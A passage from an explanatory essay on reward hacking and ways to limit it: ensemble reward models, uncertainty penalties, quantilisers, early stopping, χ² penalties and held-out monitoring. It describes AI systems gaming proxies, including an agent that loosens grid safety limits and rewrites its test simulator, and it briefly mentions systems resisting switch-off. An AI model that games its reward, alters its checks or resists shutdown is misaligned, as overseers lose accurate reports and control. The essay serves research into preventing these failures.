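A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller models judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model used to judge the results of reinforcement learning detected more reward hacking.

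Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the training data. Summaries became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the original posts. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case all five reward models favoured the change, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

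They think this happens because reward models disagree most about answers close to the line between good and bad. Training can move a model's answers far beyond that line, to a region where all the reward models make the same error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. Using several AI evaluators made the reward smoother during training, but accuracy on school mathematics problems still eventually fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

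### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Each judge's score is V + ξ, with a different ξ for each judge. Suppose all the judges score answers with lists 2 points too high. Their scores would be the same if lists really were worth 2 more points and the judges were right. More generally, adding any amount to V and subtracting it from every judge's ξ leaves all the scores unchanged.

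Disagreement can even be lowest when the risk is greatest. Suppose that J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. For five judges with σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
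|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the average score becomes much less reliable, while a penalty based on disagreement shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

Afrin and Shihab also calculated how much this matters for best-of-n. If the errors have light enough tails, the chosen answer's score is too high by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error, excluding any error that is the same for every answer. With n = 1,000, the limit is about 1.7 points when the judges' errors are independent and about 3.6 points when they correlate at 0.9.

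*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, a larger ensemble brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward would have produced. When the reward models share a bias, the trained model instead moves closer to the one that the biased reward would have produced as the ensemble grows.

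### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Developers can also penalise answers unlike those a model normally produces. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they used the size of its error as a measure of uncertainty. They subtracted a constant multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picked the answer with the highest result.

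They tested the method with a small language model on three sets of questions with known answers, but trained the small network only on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With 512 answers to choose from, the chosen answer was correct this often:

| Questions | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
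| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell as the number of answers grew. Adding the penalty removed most of that decline.

But the reward model contributed very little. On GSM8K, adding it to the penalty raised accuracy by less than a point, and on the other two sets it made the results worse. Most of the benefit came from choosing typical answers, which for these questions were apparently correct more often than the answers the reward model scored highest. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and incorrectly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

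Improving the network's predictions can also make the penalty less effective, which developers could easily overlook. When Yu and colleagues used larger networks that predicted the internal representations more accurately, the final results were slightly worse. A network that is too good at this task also predicts unusual answers well, so it doesn't flag them. Its accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor proxy for how well it detects unusual ones.

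### The price of caution

Every pessimistic method gives up some good options. Suppose one plan is certain to be worth 1 point, and another has an expected value of 10 with a standard deviation of 5. With β = 1, the second plan's effective reward is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so a pessimistic optimiser chooses the first. If the second plan's value is normally distributed, it has only about a 4 percent chance of being worse than the first.

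Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee with a similar limit. They divide the human preference data into separate parts and train a language model on each. They then combine the models so that an answer is likely only if every model gives it a high probability. Given enough data, the combined model does about as well as any way of answering that the data cover well. The guarantee does not extend to excellent answers of a kind the raters rarely saw, which may be the ones developers most want to find.

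Caution early in training may not carry over to later stages either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) saw more reward hacking after more conservative initial training. However, they compared only three settings, and their method kept the model close to its starting point instead of lowering uncertain rewards.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to accept a poor option compared with rejecting a good one. A company that produces explanations for pupils loses little by using a familiar explanation instead of a brilliant new one. A company searching for new drugs could lose most of the value of the search by rejecting every unfamiliar molecule, and it can test the promising ones before giving them to anyone.

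### Where independent doubt can come from

An uncertainty estimate can only reflect differences that its source can detect. Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from the reward model's internal representations. If these are the same for an explanation that pupils will remember next week and one they will forget, both explanations get the same score and the same penalty. Ensembles have the same weakness if all their members learned from the same teachers' ratings.

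Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding shared errors requires either extra assumptions or an outside measurement of quality, which they call an anchor. For explanations, the anchor might be a test that pupils take a week later. The company could take a sample of explanations and compare the reward models' average score for each with pupils' results on the test.

But the anchor has errors too, and the company can't tell them apart from errors that all the reward models share. Suppose the average score has an error variance of 0.92 and the anchor has an independent error variance of 1. The difference between the score and the anchor will have a variance of 1.92, so the company would estimate the average score's error variance at about twice its true value.

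A second anchor solves this problem. With anchors A₁ and A₂, the company calculates M − A₁ and M − A₂ for each explanation and takes the covariance of the two differences. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to ξ, they cancel out on average, and the covariance is 0.92. Two similar language models would make poor anchors because they probably make the same mistakes. The company could instead combine the test with interviews by teachers who haven't seen the scores or the test results.

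The company will need to repeat this estimate after it trains its writing model against the reward models, because the explanations will have changed.

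## Limiting the optimisation and noticing when the proxy fails

A company that doubts its reward model can also optimise against it less. It can choose an explanation that scores well and that a teacher could plausibly have written, rather than always using the one with the highest score.

### Choosing at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of agent called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantiliser ranks these actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

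Suppose teachers might write any of a million explanations, all equally likely, and the company sets q to 0.01. Each of the 10,000 highest-scoring explanations now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen instead of 1 in a million, and the rest have no chance. So no explanation becomes more than 1/q, or 100, times as likely as before. If P(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q and

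Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)h(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If 100 of the million explanations are dangerous, a teacher would write a dangerous one once in 10,000 times. In the worst case, all 100 are among the top scorers, and the quantiliser picks a dangerous one 1 percent of the time. A maximiser would pick a dangerous explanation every time if that explanation had the highest score.

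Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no text more than n times as likely. But if scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantiliser with q = 0.1 averages 1.75 with the same limit on harm. Taylor proved that no other strategy with that limit gets a higher average score. The essay *when to use quantilization* adds that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then picking the best action is not enough, because this still selects a single action, which may be the harmful one.

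The right q depends on how much harm the score leaves out. Suppose that scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that ξ consists only of harm, which averages 0.01 points in the base distribution:

| q | Average score | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
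| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee assumes that the effects missing from the score can only be harmful. If they can also be beneficial, large harms and equally large benefits may average out to nearly zero, and a quantiliser could pick the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that, if neither the harms nor the benefits have a limit, only pure imitation is safe. If the harm has a known limit, maximising may be the better choice.

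The base distribution also has to be safe and stay the same. A reader of the essay suggested that a bonus for passing a threshold would work like a quantiliser for teachers, because good teachers could expect to pass without drilling. The reply was that this holds only if teachers have limited ability to inflate scores, and that they may instead exploit the test as far as they can.

MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply, so an agent that uses q = 0.1 separately at each of five steps can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely.

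Random choice can also protect against faulty sensors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any state but sees a false reward in some of them. A maximiser could stay for ever in a state where the sensor wrongly shows the maximum reward. The quantilising agent visits every state, then picks at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its long-run loss is provably close to zero when only a small fraction of states are corrupted. If that fraction is 1 percent and rewards run from 0 to 1, the best threshold is 0.9.

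### Stopping before the goal can fall

Another option is to optimise the proxy as usual but stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to work out when to stop if one knows roughly how far the proxy points away from the goal.

As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, M and V are both weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the two directions, θ, measures how wrong the proxy is. If θ is less than 90 degrees, V also rises as long as the optimiser can move straight in M's direction. Eventually the optimiser reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it. M then rises less with each step, and V may start to fall.

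The rule is to stop as soon as the next step would gain less than

sin(θ) × the gain from an equally long step straight in M's direction

Suppose θ is at most 30 degrees, so this threshold is half the full gain. A step 50 degrees from M's direction gains 64 percent of the full amount. The worst possible goal is 30 degrees further from the step, at 80 degrees, so even that goal rises slightly. A step 70 degrees from M's direction gains only 34 percent, and the worst possible goal is 100 degrees from the step, so it would fall.

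Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, more optimisation eventually lowered the true reward. Early stopping prevented the decline every time, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind of world. It gives up reward because it stops once the reward would fall under at least one possible goal, even if it would still rise under most of them.

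The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle θ. The researchers could calculate θ because they had constructed both rewards. Elsewhere, people would have to estimate it, for example from expert judgements of the true reward. If they set the limit too low, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

### A penalty based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a quantity that is easier to estimate, the correlation r between the proxy and the goal under a base policy. It defines reward hacking as a case where optimising a proxy correlated in this way leads to a lower V than the base policy achieves.

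In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a distance called chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It averages the ratio between new and old probabilities, instead of the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. They prove that

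gain in V ≥ (gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows V and a part that is uncorrelated with it:

M = rV + √(1 − r²) × e

Here all three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Changing the policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Subtracting that worst case from the gain in M and dividing by r gives the bound.

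Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, V must rise by at least (2 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8, or 0.25. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so V may fall. The guarantee is much weaker for a poor proxy. With a correlation of 0.44, like the one between the reading test and the history ratings, V is certain to rise only if the proxy gains at least 90 percent of the most it could gain at that distance.

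A χ² penalty also closes the loophole that a KL penalty leaves when rewards are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, making rewards above a million occur in one text out of 100,000 gives a KL divergence of only 0.0004 bits but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

The penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues also differs from common practice by comparing how often two policies reach each situation, rather than the actions they take in it, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy each time ended up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

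They tested the method in five environments. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
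| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain in every row, though the gain in the pandemic simulation was small. Its advantage over KL was less consistent. With the language model, a KL penalty reached 16.81, and in the pandemic simulation one version of KL did better than any version of χ².

These results also use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which someone who cannot measure V could not pick. The theory suggests a weight, but it depends on r. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

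### When a less capable agent does better

These methods limit how far an agent departs from trusted behaviour. Marklund and colleagues examine an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes without such a limit.

They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold set somewhere between the outcomes of two examples. In the first, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

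To stay above the threshold, the designer has to convey a minimum amount of information about what people want:

bits needed ≥ D(T, B) / a

T is the safety threshold and B is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary score, both between 0 and 1. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability B. The last quantity, a, is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. It matters because describing one good outcome isn't enough if that outcome is impossible, so the score has to rank a huge number of alternatives correctly.

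If T is 0.5, B is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, the designer needs about 4 billion bits. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their experiment. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes. But the conclusion depends heavily on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

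The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment, that the agent maximises it perfectly, and that which outcomes are possible is unrelated to which are good. Marklund and colleagues' most doubtful assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax it by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large. This version still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the others, whereas someone who learns that a blackout in Paris is bad can guess that one in Lyon is too.

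The same proxy can be useful when the agent is less capable. In their example, an AI agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent reduces them by loosening the safety limits, and it rewrites the simulator to pass the tests. An agent that can't do either might reduce outages by fixing bugs. Goldilocks' Law, their theorem about weak optimisation, covers an agent that maximises λ times the proxy, minus its KL divergence from the starting policies. A smaller λ means weaker optimisation, but the theorem gives no way to find a λ that works.

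*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a more general argument for limits. It holds that some discrepancy between a developer's intention and a trained model is inevitable, and that the effect of this discrepancy under strong optimisation depends on the tail of its distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed. Nobody can know that tail without knowing V, so nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model.

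Marklund and colleagues prove a result under strict assumptions, whereas Maier and colleagues make weaker assumptions and reach a less certain conclusion. Maier and colleagues call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default", but acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions. Their argument also makes the limit on optimisation hard to set, because if nobody can locate the point where harm begins, we can't tell how large the safety margin should be.

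Finding that point in advance would matter less if people could recognise it when they reached it. Maier and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for very capable systems, which might resist correction by the time anyone notices a problem. In most present uses of a proxy, people can still stop after things start to go wrong.

### Watching a second measure

A developer can check whether the proxy is failing by using a held-out measure, which is kept out of training. This measure may be too expensive to apply to every output, so the developer applies it to a sample. The results show whether outputs are still improving on average and whether those with higher proxy scores are still better.

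Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using citations, legal jargon and length as the proxy reward. They tracked whether its answers were correct but did not reward correctness. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent.

After training, the model reached a yes or no on only 10.9 percent of the questions, down from 90.0 percent before. The model was instructed to put its answer last, and each response was limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. The responses grew until they reached the limit, and the answer was often cut off. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1 on the proxy, compared with an average of about 1.0 late in training.

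Spot checks would have caught this early. On a separate set of 84 questions, the model answered 42 correctly after 15 of the 476 training steps but only 28 after 45 steps, while the proxy score was rising.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy and correctness over a moving window of recent answers. The correlation stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02, so a developer who had checked it at the start could have rejected the proxy before training. In other cases, a falling correlation can be a false alarm because V keeps rising under benign Goodhart, so a developer also needs to watch the average of the second measure.

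The choice of second measure matters a lot. For the correlation, Sahoo and Shenk counted a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. A model that always guesses and a model that never answers both average zero on this scale. On the 320 questions, the average would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.035, which looks much less alarming than the fall in accuracy.

They had also designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly. It depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy rewarded, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. Another check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it detected in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed, but only a search of a case database could show whether the cases existed.

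The study used one model, one training run and a deliberately crude proxy. Sahoo and Shenk did not repeat the test with a higher length limit, so they can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Either way, measuring accuracy revealed the failure because the proxy did not reward accuracy, while the score for lawyerly style shared the proxy's main weakness.

### Change the proxy, or stop

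When a proxy starts to fail, one response Neth discusses is to replace it with a proxy that works in the new situation, optimise that for a while, and then replace it again.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had worked out an exact version of this. They calculate how much V would change if a little more of the budget went to each feature, and build a proxy from the features with the largest and smallest changes. In Neth's example with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, a school at (4, 2) gains four times as much from a little extra spending on y as on x, so it should move resources from x to y. If the optimiser holds the other features constant and the proxy is updated as the state changes, the process ends at the best possible state.

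Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, since any of them may eventually need to go into the proxy. They also have to know how V responds to each one, and people who knew all this would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other features constant is difficult if nobody can measure them. The proof also relies on Compactness, which Neth considers too strict. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy sometimes helps.

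Neth's other proposal, "chill optimization", requires much less knowledge. People construct the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop when V starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether V is rising or falling, not its exact value. This may never reach the best state, and the first step may make things worse, but it prevents a long decline.

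It can be hard to know even whether V is rising or falling. A school that cuts art lessons to make time for reading may not see the effects for years. A decline may also have a cause other than the proxy. Pupils' well-being could fall because of a recession while the reading programme is helping them, and stopping the programme would then be a mistake. The board could check this by leaving some schools out of the programme for comparison. Neth adds that laws or institutions may keep an optimisation going after people know it is failing, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth thinks that getting AI systems to accept being switched off is probably easier than constructing the best proxy for every situation.

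### Who checks the check?

All these ways of noticing failure need a second measure, which has its own discrepancy. A third measure could check the second, but it would need checking too. If people start to optimise the second measure, it can fail in the same way as the first. For example, an audit test fails this way once schools drill for it.

In practice, a costly measure that people rarely use can stop this regress, because rare use puts little optimisation pressure on it. Suppose the company saves ten versions of its writing model during training and tests each one on pupils a week after they read its explanations. If each version has a 1 percent chance of a badly inflated result, and the company keeps the version with the best result, the chance that it keeps a badly overrated one is at most 10 percent. This is the same kind of limit as the quantiliser's. In contrast, Sahoo and Shenk's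 training run used the proxy about 15,000 times, and the scores kept changing what the model wrote next.

An expensive measure is partly protected from over-optimisation because it costs too much to use at every training step. It can also assess the goal more directly, for example by testing whether pupils still remember an explanation a week later.

The second measure can be imperfect, but its errors must differ from the reward model's. People used early thermometers to correct the sense of touch, and later corrected the thermometers. Similarly, the test after a week may be noisy and fail to measure curiosity, but it can still reveal that the reward model has begun to favour long, forgettable explanations.

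The protection weakens as the company tests more versions. If it tests a thousand instead of ten, the limit of 10 percent rises to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The company can slow this down by writing new questions for each test and withholding the results from the people who design the reward. It can also save a separate check, such as interviews with pupils, for the version it intends to release. If that version fails and the company revises it, the interviews become part of the optimisation too.
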